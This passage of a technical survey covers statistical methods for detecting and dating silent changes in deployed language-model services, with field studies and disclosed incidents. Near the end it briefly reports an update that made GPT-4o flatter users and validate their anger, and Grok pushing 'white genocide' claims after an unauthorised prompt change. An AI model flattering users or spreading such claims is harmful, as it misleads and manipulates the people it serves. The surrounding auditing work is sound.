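One common remedy is to use differences between neighbouring readings, since only one difference contains the change. Bastian and colleagues do this to set the threshold for their confidence intervals. Half the average squared difference estimates $\sigma^2$ correctly if the readings are independent, as their main theory assumes. If neighbouring readings have correlation $\varphi$, it estimates $\sigma^2(1-\varphi)$ instead. When $\varphi = 0.5$, that is $0.5\sigma^2$, a sixth of the long-run variance, so the threshold would be too low by a factor of about 2.4.

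*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis* uses readings that are further apart. With a bandwidth of $\ell$ hours, its estimator combines four readings spaced $2\ell$ hours apart,

$$0.19X_t+0.28X_{t-2\ell}+0.38X_{t-4\ell}-0.86X_{t-6\ell}.$$

The unrounded weights sum to zero, which removes any constant average, and their squares sum to 1, which preserves the variance. The estimator then sums the covariances of this new series at lags shorter than $\ell$. If $\ell$ is 24 hours, each combination spans six days, so a change affects only 144 of about 2,000 combinations. In the running example, this removes about nine-tenths of the distortion. By the paper's approximation, the estimate still has a typical error of about 17%, which carries over directly to the width of the interval.

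Liu and colleagues use another safeguard when estimating covariances between coordinates. They divide the record into three blocks, estimate the covariances in each, and take the median. A single change can spoil only one block, so at least two of the three estimates are sound. This would also work for the long-run variance of a projected series, if the record contains at most one change.

### Correlation between coordinates

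Correlation between the coordinates of a single reading can widen the interval, as it did in an earlier example, or narrow it, depending on whether it raises or lowers the variance of the noise along the jump direction.

In this example, two coordinates each have noise level 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so they are usually high or low together. The table shows three changes with a jump size of 0.5, assuming the readings are independent and the direction is known.

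| Change | Noise variance along the jump | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates rise by 0.35 | 1.8 | 79 hours |
| One rises by 0.35 and the other falls by 0.35 | 0.2 | 9 hours |
| Only one coordinate moves, by 0.5 | 1 | 44 hours |

A rise in both coordinates looks like ordinary noise, but the noise rarely raises one coordinate while lowering the other.

In the last row, the auditor can do better by using the coordinate that didn't move. The two coordinates share much of their noise, so subtracting 0.8 times this one's value from the other reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 without affecting the jump. This narrows the interval to ±16 hours. Wang and Samworth show that the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a reading, so their modified version of inspect multiplies the estimated direction by an estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$.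 In simulations with 1,000 readings of 500 correlated coordinates, this brought the direction closer to the best one at every threshold they tried. However, estimating $\Sigma^{-1}$ for 768 coordinates from 2,160 readings would require some assumption about its structure, such as that most pairs of coordinates are unrelated once the others are taken into account.

Liu and colleagues study the case where every pair of coordinates has the same correlation, as might happen if server load moved them all together. With a correlation of 0.5 and all constants set to one, the jump needed to detect a change in all 768 coordinates rises from 0.28 to about 1.3. The jump needed to detect a change in at most four coordinates falls by 29%. When so few coordinates change, the test can estimate the shared noise well from the median of the CUSUMs at a given date and subtract it.

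The auditor can account for both kinds of correlation by first projecting the readings and then estimating the long-run variance of the projected series. The value of $\varphi$ may differ between directions. For example, if busy periods push every coordinate upwards, persistent noise will be strongest for changes that also push every coordinate upwards.

### What the theory guarantees

Wang and Samworth extend their guarantee for a single change to stationary normal noise, meaning noise whose variance and correlations stay the same throughout the record. Each coordinate may be correlated with its own past but not with other coordinates. They assume that the analyst knows $\sigma$ and a number $B$ that limits the total correlation. For $\varphi = 0.5$, $B$ can be $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots = 2$. The condition on the strength of the change becomes

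$$\frac{C\sigma}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\tau}\sqrt{\frac{kB\log(np)}{n}} \le 1,$$

and the error is at most $C'\sigma^2B\log n/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ readings with probability at least $1-12/n$.

If we leave out the constants, the left-hand side rises from 0.80 to about 1.45 in the running example, and the error bound becomes 7.5 times as large. Only a factor of 2 in that increase comes from $B$, and the rest comes from replacing $\log\log n$ with $\log n$, which may just reflect a cruder proof. The probability is now a useful 99.4%, whereas the formula for independent readings gave a negative number.

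Only the algorithm's soft threshold needs to change. The theoretical threshold is now about 15, and scaling the practical one to the noisier CUSUMs raises it from 2.1 to 3.6. Each affected coordinate's noise-free CUSUM is only 3.7, so little of the signal would remain after thresholding, and the ±132-hour interval, which assumes a good estimate of the direction, would be too narrow. The running example, averaged over 7.7-hour blocks, resembles a record of 280 nearly independent readings with a jump of 0.8 noise levels. In the closest of Wang and Samworth's simulations, the typical error was 13 readings, which would be about 100 hours here, so an error of four days or more seems likely.

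For detection, Liu and colleagues treat correlation over time only when all the coordinates may change. If $B$ now limits the total correlation between a reading and all the others, the minimax rate is

$$Bp+(1+B)\bigl(\sqrt{p\log\log(8n)}+\log\log(8n)\bigr),$$

as long as $B$ is at most of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. The factor $1+B$ reflects the smaller number of effectively independent readings. The term $Bp$ arises because the analyst does not know how large the sum of squared CUSUMs should be without a change. With $B = 2$, as for $\varphi = 0.5$, the jump needed in the running example rises from 0.28 to about 1.8. Without the $Bp$ term it would be about 0.5.

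That rate covers the worst case, in which the correlation may vary over the record. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis* assumes stationary noise, so its tests can estimate the correlation from the record and avoid the $Bp$ term. The theory also requires the noise to have light tails and the correlation to decay quickly. The long-run variance must stay within fixed limits in every direction, however many coordinates there are. Server load that moved all the coordinates together would violate this condition, because the variance of the shared noise would grow with the number of coordinates.

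For a change well inside the record, the paper proves that the date at which the sum of squares peaks has an error of order

$$\frac{\sqrt p}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}+\frac{\sqrt n}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\ \text{readings},$$

with the noise level set to 1. This comes to about 200 hours in the running example with constants set to one. For the maximum, the corresponding bound is about 1,700 hours, most of the record. Both bounds grow with the length of the record, unlike the scale $\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so they are probably far from the best possible.

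The paper's dating simulations used 400 correlated readings of 500 coordinates, with jump sizes of about 1.9 and 2.5. The maximum was more accurate when few coordinates moved, and the sum was more accurate when many did. Choosing whichever gave the smaller p-value kept the error fairly small throughout. On real data, the two can give very different dates. In a panel of 119 monthly US economic series, the sum put the change in April 2022 and the maximum put it in June 2020, although both were highly significant.

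None of these results gives a limit distribution for the date. Wang and Samworth prove only an error bound, and the limit distributions in *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis* are for its tests. Replacing the variance with the long-run variance is standard for a single series. The ±132-hour interval uses the same replacement for a direction estimated from hundreds of correlated coordinates, and neither paper proves that this is valid.

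Bastian and colleagues come closer, since their intervals don't depend on a limit distribution for an estimated date. They prove that the approximation behind the intervals also holds for correlated readings if the scan weights short and long stretches somewhat differently. But they leave estimating the long-run covariance to other work, and they simulate only live monitoring with independent readings. They also cite confidence intervals for a related problem, changes in high-dimensional regression models with correlated data. The moment-based intervals of Luo and colleagues also allow correlation, but not with so many coordinates in so short a record.

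For large jumps, the long-run variance is not enough to determine the error in the estimated date. The error also depends on the joint distribution of the few readings around the change, which the analyst would have to model. An update to the serving software could also alter the noise, violating the assumption that it is stationary. For example, if a provider adopted the batch-independent arithmetic that Thinking Machines tested, the fluctuations at temperature zero might almost disappear while the averages barely moved.

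## Can a change in users or a gradual rollout be mistaken for a change in the model?

The auditor in the running example sends the same prompts every hour, so only the answers can change. When a company measures the answers its customers receive, the prompts can change too, because customers may start asking for different things. A gradual switch to a new model causes problems with either kind of record.

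### How the traffic mix moves the average

Let $w_g(t)$ be the share of requests at time $t$ that are of type $g$, and let $\mu_g$ be the model's average output for that type. The average over all requests is

$$\bar\mu(t)=\sum_g w_g(t)\,\mu_g.$$

A change in the model alters $\mu_g$, while a change in the traffic mix alters $w_g$. The table shows the average response length in tokens for a service with two types of request.

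| Situation | Coding | Other | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% coding | 800 | 300 | 450 |
| 60% coding, same model | 800 | 300 | 600 |
| 60% coding, new model with answers a quarter shorter | 600 | 225 | 450 |

In the second row, the overall average rises by a third although the model is the same. In the third row, the model changes a lot but the overall average stays the same. A CUSUM of that average would report a false change in the second row and miss the real one in the third.

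Usage can shift this much within months. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) shows programming rising from 11% of the tokens passing through its gateway in May 2025 to around 50% in November. The share of requests may have risen less if coding requests are longer than others. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), one topic's share of conversations rose from 34% in January 2025 to 60% in June.

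A shift in usage that takes months is unlikely to be mistaken for a sudden model update, but some shifts are faster. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind OpenRouter's chart, found that spikes in the use of open models coincided with major releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When customers leave for a new model, the mix of users at their old endpoint also changes.

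New groups of users may change the prompts a model receives more than the passage of time does. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared real prompts sent to OpenAI models using MAUVE, a score that falls towards 0 as two collections of text become less alike. The score averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods within about a year, but only 0.05 for prompts from different places. An endpoint's average output could therefore shift sharply when it becomes available in a new country.

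Quality scores have the same weakness. In one experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the model stayed the same, but its measured performance fell because the prompts were too hard for it from step 200 onward. An alarm would correctly warn that users were getting worse answers, but its date would mark the change in the prompts.

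### Fixed prompts, separate types and reweighting

Fixed probe prompts remove the problem by keeping every $w_g$ constant. This approach assumes that the provider treats probes like any other request, and it can only detect changes that affect the chosen prompts. If an update affects one request type in a hundred and the auditor has picked 100 prompts at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them is affected.

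A company with its own logs can instead compare answers within each request type, using one coordinate per type. In the table, the "coding" and "other" columns change only when the model does. This method assumes that requests within a type stay alike and that the labels are accurate. The first assumption fails if coding requests shift from short scripts to long projects. As for the second, if a classifier mislabels one request in ten, the average for requests labelled "coding" rises from 697 to 766 tokens when the true share of coding goes from 30% to 60%. That is nearly half of the original false change of 150 tokens.

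Labels for real traffic are fairly rough. In OpenRouter's study, an automatic classifier labelled about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Some prompts received several labels, and the labels are consistent only from May 2025. Changing the classifier partway through a record could itself create a change point.

Reweighting combines the types using fixed shares. With coding's share fixed at 30%, the reweighted average stays at 450 tokens when only the mix changes, and falls to 337.5 when the answers become a quarter shorter. This method needs some requests of every type throughout, and it becomes noisy when a type is rare. If coding rises to 60% of requests, 1,000 requests reweighted to the old shares are about as informative as 727 requests with the old mix. If coding falls to 1%, they are only about as informative as 105, because ten coding requests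 stand in for 300. These figures assume that answers are equally noisy in both types. A reweighted average can also hide opposite changes in different types, so it is better to keep the types separate when there are enough requests.

### Looking for a change in the relation between requests and answers

A more flexible approach models the answer as a function of the request and looks for a change in that function. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed MEND, which does this even when the inputs drift, in *Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution*. For each candidate date, MEND fits one model to the data before it and another to the data after it, then measures how much their predictions differ. It takes the date with the largest difference as its estimate of when the function changed.

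MEND tests whether drift in the inputs could explain that difference by keeping each request with its answer but drawing a new time label for the pair, with probabilities from a model of when each kind of request tends to arrive. In the two-type example, with as many requests before the shift as after it, a coding request would get a late label two-thirds of the time and any other request 36% of the time. The relabelled records keep the original drift in requests but remove any change in how the AI model answers. If the original difference is larger than nearly all of those from relabelled records, the way the AI model answers has probably changed.

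In one set of simulations by Huang and colleagues, each record had 100 observations at each of ten time points. When only the inputs drifted, the faster version of MEND reported a change in 5.4% of records, while three other methods did so in 47% to 63%. When the relation also changed, MEND found the exact time point in 65% of records, compared with 58% for the best of the other methods. But choosing among ten time points is much easier than choosing among 2,160 hours. The method also assumes independent observations and a single sudden change.

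MEND also needs extra inputs to estimate when each kind of request arrives. These inputs don't need scored answers, so a company could take them from its logs. But no amount of data helps if a kind of request appears only after the change, because there are no earlier answers to compare with the later ones.

Unrecorded features of the requests are a more serious problem. *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization* (2024) points out that an apparent change in the relation between inputs and outputs may only reflect a shift in the inputs. Huang and colleagues' application may be an example. They modelled which emergency patients a hospital admitted in 2022, using details such as age and vital signs, and found a change in November, at the start of the influenza season. The data did not record influenza, so the patients may have changed while the admission rules stayed the same. Similarly,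 a company that records the length of each prompt but not its language could mistake an influx of Spanish speakers for a new model.

### Change points in regression

Cho and Li (2026), in *Covariance scanning for adaptively optimal change point detection in high-dimensional linear models*, study a simpler relation with many input features. If $x_t$ is the list of $p$ features of a request and $Y_t$ is one measurement of the answer, their model is

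$$Y_t=x_t^\top\beta_0+\varepsilon_t\quad(t\le z),\qquad Y_t=x_t^\top\beta_1+\varepsilon_t\quad(t>z).$$

Cho and Li multiply the output by each feature and compute a CUSUM of each product, because estimating the coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ at every candidate date would be slow. The features have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the average list of products is $\Sigma\beta_0$ before the change and $\Sigma\beta_1$ after it. This turns a change in the relation into a change in an average, which the methods described earlier can look for.

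One version of the method uses the largest CUSUM at each date, and another uses a corrected sum of squares. As with changes in the mean, the sum works better when more than about $\sqrt{p\log\log n}$ coordinates change, which is about 40 for 768 features and 2,160 requests. This counts the non-zero entries in $\Sigma^{1/2}(\beta_1-\beta_0)$, so correlation between features can make a change in one coefficient behave like a change in many. A third version combines the two and can then refine the date by projection, much as inspect and U-PRA do.

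This statistical model is unrealistic for live traffic. It assumes normal, independent inputs and a linear relation, and its most problematic assumption is that the input covariance $\Sigma$ never changes. For example, a single feature, such as prompt length minus its average, might have a coefficient of 2. If users start sending a wider range of lengths and the feature's variance rises from 1 to 1.5, the average product of the feature and the response rises from 2 to 3, and the method would report a change in the AI model when only the traffic had changed.

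It is better suited to an auditor who draws prompts at random from a fixed pool, because the input distribution then stays the same by design. Such an auditor could find updates that don't change the average output, such as one that lengthens answers to long prompts and shortens answers to short ones.

### Subtracting a reference model

The company can also send each request to a second model it knows has not changed, and track the difference between the two outputs. If the second model is an exact copy of the original, the average difference is zero until the update, whatever the traffic mix. Richter and colleagues' audit against a certified version relies on the same kind of comparison, but a customer of a closed model rarely has a copy of the original.

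Using a different model as the reference removes only part of the effect. Suppose the reference model's answers average 700 tokens for coding and 350 for other requests. The deployed model's answers are then 100 tokens longer on coding and 50 shorter on other requests. When coding goes from 30% to 60% of requests, the average difference rises from −5 to +40, so the false change shrinks from 150 tokens to 45. It would disappear only if the two models differed by the same amount on every type of request.

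Subtracting the reference model's outputs can also add noise. If both models' outputs have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ across requests, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is lower than the original variance only if $\rho$ is above one half. The reference model must also stay fixed, including its system prompt and serving software, so it is safest for the company to run it on its own computers.

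### When only some requests reach the new model

Even with a constant mix of requests, a provider may send only some of them to a new model. If the share is $r$, the average reading moves by $r\delta$ instead of $\delta$. The scale of the dating error becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The table applies this to the running example, assuming that the auditor knows the jump direction.

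| Share of requests | Jump, in noise levels | Noise-free CUSUM peak | Error scale | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 11.6 | 4 hours | 44 hours |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.8 | 16 hours | 7 days |
| 25% | 0.125 | 2.9 | 64 hours | 29 days |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.2 | 400 hours | 184 days |

At 10%, the error scale is a hundred times as large, and the interval is wider than the 90-day record. The CUSUM peak would also be indistinguishable from noise, so the auditor probably wouldn't know that anything had changed.

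An auditor can detect a partial rollout much sooner from individual answers than from averages if some answers reveal which model wrote them. Suppose the new model sometimes gives an answer that the old one never gives. If the auditor sends 25 requests an hour, 10% reach the new model and all of those get that answer, it will appear about once every 24 minutes. If a fraction $r$ of requests reach the new model, the expected wait for the first such answer is $1/r$ times as long as under a full rollout, compared with $1/r^2$ times for averages.

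The provider might also move whole accounts to the new model instead of individual requests. An auditor with one account would then see no change until that account switched, and then the full change at once. The estimated date could be precise but wrong for most other customers.

### What "the date" means during a gradual rollout

A provider that increases the share over several weeks produces a ramp instead of a step. Song, Banerjee and Kosorok (2014), in *Asymptotics for change-point models under varying degrees of mis-specification*, study what happens when an analyst fits a single step to a smooth curve. Without noise, the best split is where the curve equals the average of the two fitted levels,

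$$f(s)=\tfrac12\,(\text{average up to } s+\text{average after } s).$$

If a steady rollout runs from day 30 to day 60 of a 90-day record, the CUSUM peaks on day 45, when half of the requests reach the new model. If the rollout runs from day 60 to day 90, the CUSUM peaks between days 70 and 71, when 35% of requests reach the new model. Adding 30 more days of readings moves that peak to day 74. If the change were sudden, more readings would not move the peak in noise-free data. An auditor can therefore look for a gradual rollout by repeating the estimate with different end dates.

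A steady drift over the whole record also produces a peak in the CUSUM, exactly in the middle. If the mix of requests has been drifting for months, a CUSUM of the overall average can therefore give a highly significant date on which nothing special happened.

The estimated date of a gradual change is also less precise, because neighbouring split points fit the data almost equally well. Song and colleagues explain that the error then shrinks only with the cube root of the number of observations. Eight times as many queries would therefore only halve the error, but would divide it by eight for a small sudden step. For the 30-day rollout in the middle of the running example, the corresponding limit distribution gives a 95% interval of about ±10 days, compared with ±44 hours for a sudden change.

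The limit for a sudden step can still approximate a very steep ramp well. In simulations, Song and colleagues found that a steep curve was indistinguishable from a step in small samples but not in large ones. A rollout completed in six hours would make little difference to an interval of ±44 hours. For cases in between, Song and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate on random subsets of the data of different sizes to see how quickly its error shrinks as the subsets grow.

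Some providers roll out a new model in stages. If a provider sends 10% of requests to the new model after day 40, 50% after day 50 and everything after day 60, the noise-free CUSUM in the running example is 8.3, 9.9 and 9.9 at the three dates. With noise, the auditor would usually estimate day 50 or day 60, and rarely day 40, when the first customers were affected. A regulator may want that first date, but a developer is more likely to want the day the change reached their own application. A report on a gradual change should state whether its date refers to the start, the halfway point or the end.

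### Daily and weekly cycles

Usage also varies with the time of day. In *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), students' use of an AI tutor peaked at around 11:00, almost stopped between 2:00 and 5:00, and dropped at weekends. If people ask for coding help at work and chat in the evening, the average output will also vary over the day.

Fixed prompts may not remove these cycles entirely. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute 20% of the variation in the average score to daily and weekly rhythms, which together had a range of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that the provider may have used cheaper ways of running the model at busy times, but they could not observe this.

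The evidence for these rhythms is not very strong. Tschisgale and Wulff found no peak at exactly 24 hours, which they explain by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. The spacing of the reported peaks implies that they searched about 88 frequencies. If their 95% threshold applies to each frequency separately, four or five would cross it by chance, and they found six.

Cycles barely affect a CUSUM over a long record, because the highs and lows cancel. In the middle of the running example, a daily cycle that swings two noise levels above and below its average adds at most about 0.7 to a coordinate's CUSUM. But over a single day, the same cycle produces a CUSUM of 6.2, above the earlier threshold of 5. If weekends differ from weekdays by one noise level, a CUSUM computed from Monday to Sunday reaches 5.9 on Friday night. Methods that search many short intervals for several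 changes could therefore report a false change before and after every weekend.

The auditor can subtract from each reading the average for its hour of the week. A 90-day record of hourly readings has about 13 for each of the 168 hours, and a lasting change stays visible because the same correction applies before and after it. However, if the provider serves a cheaper model every afternoon, this subtraction hides that too. The auditor can instead compare whole weeks, as Aubakirova and colleagues do, but this dates the change less precisely. The auditor should also avoid sampling at intervals slightly longer or shorter than a day. Querying every 25 hours, for example, makes a daily cycle appear as a slow wave that repeats every 25 days, which looks much more like a real change.

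### Coordinates that change at different times

Inspect and the other projection methods assume that every affected coordinate changes at the same reading. In a staged rollout, regions, accounts or request types may change on different days, and a single estimated date blends those days.

Bastian and colleagues avoid this by computing separate confidence intervals for each coordinate. Their method compares neighbouring blocks of readings, starting with short blocks. Intervals for the same coordinate can't overlap, and the chosen error rate applies to the intervals for all coordinates together.

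This joint guarantee lets an auditor establish the order of events. Suppose the auditor has one account in each of ten regions and treats each as a coordinate. If the jump is twice the noise level and the threshold is 5, a comparison needs about 13 readings on each side, so each interval is about a day long. If the interval for Germany ends before the one for Japan begins, the rollout probably reached Germany first.

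The guarantee is also more reliable on a ramp than a limit distribution is. A block comparison in which the average never moves contains only noise, so each reported interval should overlap at least part of the ramp. But daily cycles do move the average, so the method would report them as changes unless the auditor had already removed them. Small jumps also make it hard to tell which region changed first. With a jump of only 0.5 in each region, the intervals would last the 17 days calculated earlier, so the intervals for regions that changed a week apart would usually overlap.

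Some changes also reverse, as when a provider tests a new version for a few days and withdraws it. Bastian and colleagues applied their live monitor to air pollution at 69 stations in California in 2018, when wildfires raised the readings at different places and times. At three neighbouring stations, the monitor raised an alarm during a summer spike, while an earlier method missed that spike and reacted only to one in the winter. An auditor using the earlier method would have had a plausible date, but for the winter spike instead of the summer one.

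The pattern across coordinates can help separate changes in the model from changes in its users. If the average output shifts within the same hour for coding, translation and casual chat, a model update is more likely than three groups of users changing their habits together. If the output shifts for only one type of task, over several weeks, a change in its users is more likely, though a gradual rollout limited to that type of task would look the same. An auditor could distinguish the two using fixed probe prompts of that type, but only if they were already sending them before the shift began.

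## What has monitoring of real model services found, and how well were the changes dated?

Chauvin and colleagues ran their log-probability test on live services as well as on TinyChange. For more than four months in 2025, they sent the letter "x" every hour to endpoints from ten providers. Tracking time varied by endpoint and averaged 83 days. The table gives the total tracking time across each provider's endpoints.

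| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of tracking | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
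| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints. If changes occur independently at the overall rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of at least one suspected change in 90 days and about a 2% chance of two or more. But Nebius's endpoint for the model Hermes 4 405B had three suspected changes between August and October, so an auditor can't always assume a single change.

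Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect these models to be more stable. Most of the tracked endpoints served open models, which explains only part of the imbalance. Assuming every endpoint from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served a closed model, endpoints with open models changed about 1.1 times a year and those with closed models about 0.3 times. The difference may come from the hosting companies rather than the models, since several companies can serve the same open weights with different software and hardware.

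Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a change or gave a date.

### What the detection rule dates

The study therefore had no independent record of when each service changed (ground truth). Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues used the statistic $S$ described earlier to compare the average log-probabilities in two adjacent windows of 24 readings. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own running mean.

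The first condition alone excludes most small changes. An $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' log-probabilities moved by 1 on average, and a move of 1 multiplies or divides a probability by 2.7. The test that detected a single step of fine-tuning on TinyChange had no such minimum. The field results therefore provide little evidence about how often providers make small changes.

The rule also detects dense changes more easily than sparse ones. If an endpoint returns 20 log-probabilities and only one moves, it has to move by 20 to bring the average shift to 1.0. A shift of 5 would be obvious in a plot, but the rule would miss it. The 37 changes therefore don't show whether real updates are sparse.

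The time of a threshold crossing is also a poor estimate of when the change happened. Suppose, ignoring noise, that $S$ would reach 2 once the newer window held only readings from after the change. Twelve hours after the change, half of that window holds new readings, and $S$ reaches the threshold of 1.0. The newest reading is then 12 hours after the change, and the boundary between the windows is 12 hours before the change. If $S$ would instead reach 4, the crossing comes after six hours, when the boundary is 18 hours too early. The error depends on the size of the change, so an analyst can't remove it by subtracting a fixed delay.

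The condition on standard deviations can also distort the result. The running mean and standard deviation cover 100 values of $S$, and the rise in $S$ inflates both. If those values run up to the current hour, a noise-free change stays 12 standard deviations above the mean for only its first three hours. For $S$ to reach 1.0 in that time, the complete change would need an $S$ of 8, which means probabilities changing by a factor of about 3,000. Either the rule used older values for comparison, or all 37 changes were very large.

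The stored readings could give much better dates. In the noise-free example, $S$ peaks when the boundary between the windows is exactly at the change, so the peak is a better estimate than the crossing. U-PRA starts with a similar comparison of adjacent windows and then refines the date by projection. If 20 log-probabilities move by at least 1.0 on average, the jump size is at least $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. If each one fluctuates independently by 0.5, the jump is about nine times the noise level, and a good estimator would almost always find the exact hour.

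Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM control charts in future work, but these charts look for changes as data arrive and would still need a separate step to estimate when a change happened.

One event in the study does have a firm date. OpenAI began refusing one-token requests made through OpenRouter between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025. The refusals returned an error message, so the hourly requests were enough to identify the hour without statistical analysis.

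### Near-ties and fingerprints on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT, the method based on near-ties, to monitor 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They measured how far the answers had moved from the reference answers using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for an equally long period.

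Eight endpoints met this condition, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. With only eight changes, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.0 to 4.7. The two studies also tracked different endpoints.

The rule can't find a change in the first or last four days, or one that the provider reverses within four days. It probably also misses many small updates. If a prompt had two equally common answers and now always gets one of them, the distance is 0.5, but the rule requires more than 0.5. The rule mostly picks up changes that introduce new answers, as replacing the whole model would.

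One of the eight matches a public record. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Under its policy, Together AI redirects customers after three days' notice if the new model is an upgrade from the same lineage. If the behaviour is materially different, customers have to switch themselves, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". The company listed this redirect as a same-lineage upgrade.

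Two more of the eight concerned the model DeepSeek-V3-0324, at the hosting companies Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced a redirect of that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made a similar swap, but Together AI's announcement cannot confirm that they did.

The Mistral case confirms that the monitor found a real change, but it is only a rough test of dating. The readings and the announcement are both dated to the nearest day, and replacing an entire model is about the easiest kind of change to assign a date to.

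Leshin and colleagues also run their embedding monitor on commercial endpoints. They usually collect a new set of answers, or "fingerprint", every few hours. The monitor compares each fingerprint with a baseline, reports a change once the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold, and then starts again with a new baseline.

In December 2025, it reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The log-probability study lacked this kind of confirmation, but Leshin and colleagues don't compare the time of the alarm with the time of the switch.

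Their results for one version of the model Kimi K2 were harder to interpret. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint triggered a report, so a list of change points is not a useful description of that endpoint. DeepInfra may have been changing its service constantly or sending requests to several kinds of hardware in varying proportions. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such routing makes it hard to tell a change from permanent instability.

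The monitor raised no false alarms in tests on a model that Leshin and colleagues hosted themselves. But that endpoint lacked the shifting traffic and mixed hardware of a commercial service, so the false-alarm rate may be higher in commercial use.

### Incidents with disclosed dates

Companies sometimes publish accounts of what changed and when, usually after complaints. In principle, an auditor who had been recording the service could compare these dates with dates estimated from the record.

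Three infrastructure faults overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025. The first, on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a longer-context version. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that this fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.

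Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not investigate until late in the month. It fixed the routing on 4 September and published dates for the fault on 9 September, 35 days after it began.

An auditor sending 25 requests an hour would have had about one misrouted request every five hours at first, and four an hour at the peak. A method designed to find a single change would probably have dated it to 29 August, when the fault became much more common, rather than 5 August, when it began. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%, so an auditor there would probably have seen nothing.

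About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, a higher share than that of affected requests. Routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. An auditor would therefore have learned less from repeated requests within one conversation than from the same number of requests each sent in a separate conversation.

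The other two faults began on 25 August. One occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The other was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

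An hourly record would therefore show a gradual change, a sudden one and another gradual one within six days. The output would end where it started, so a method that searches short intervals would have the best chance of finding the episode. Some users had also seen the new model in a small trial before 24 April.

On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of xAI's Grok bot on X. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) quotes xAI's estimate that the change took effect at about 3:15 AM PST. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took more than a day to explain it.

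In July, a code update added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt and caused what xAI called "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. A daily monitor would have taken at most one reading in that time. An hourly monitor would have taken about 16, too few to fill a 24-reading window.

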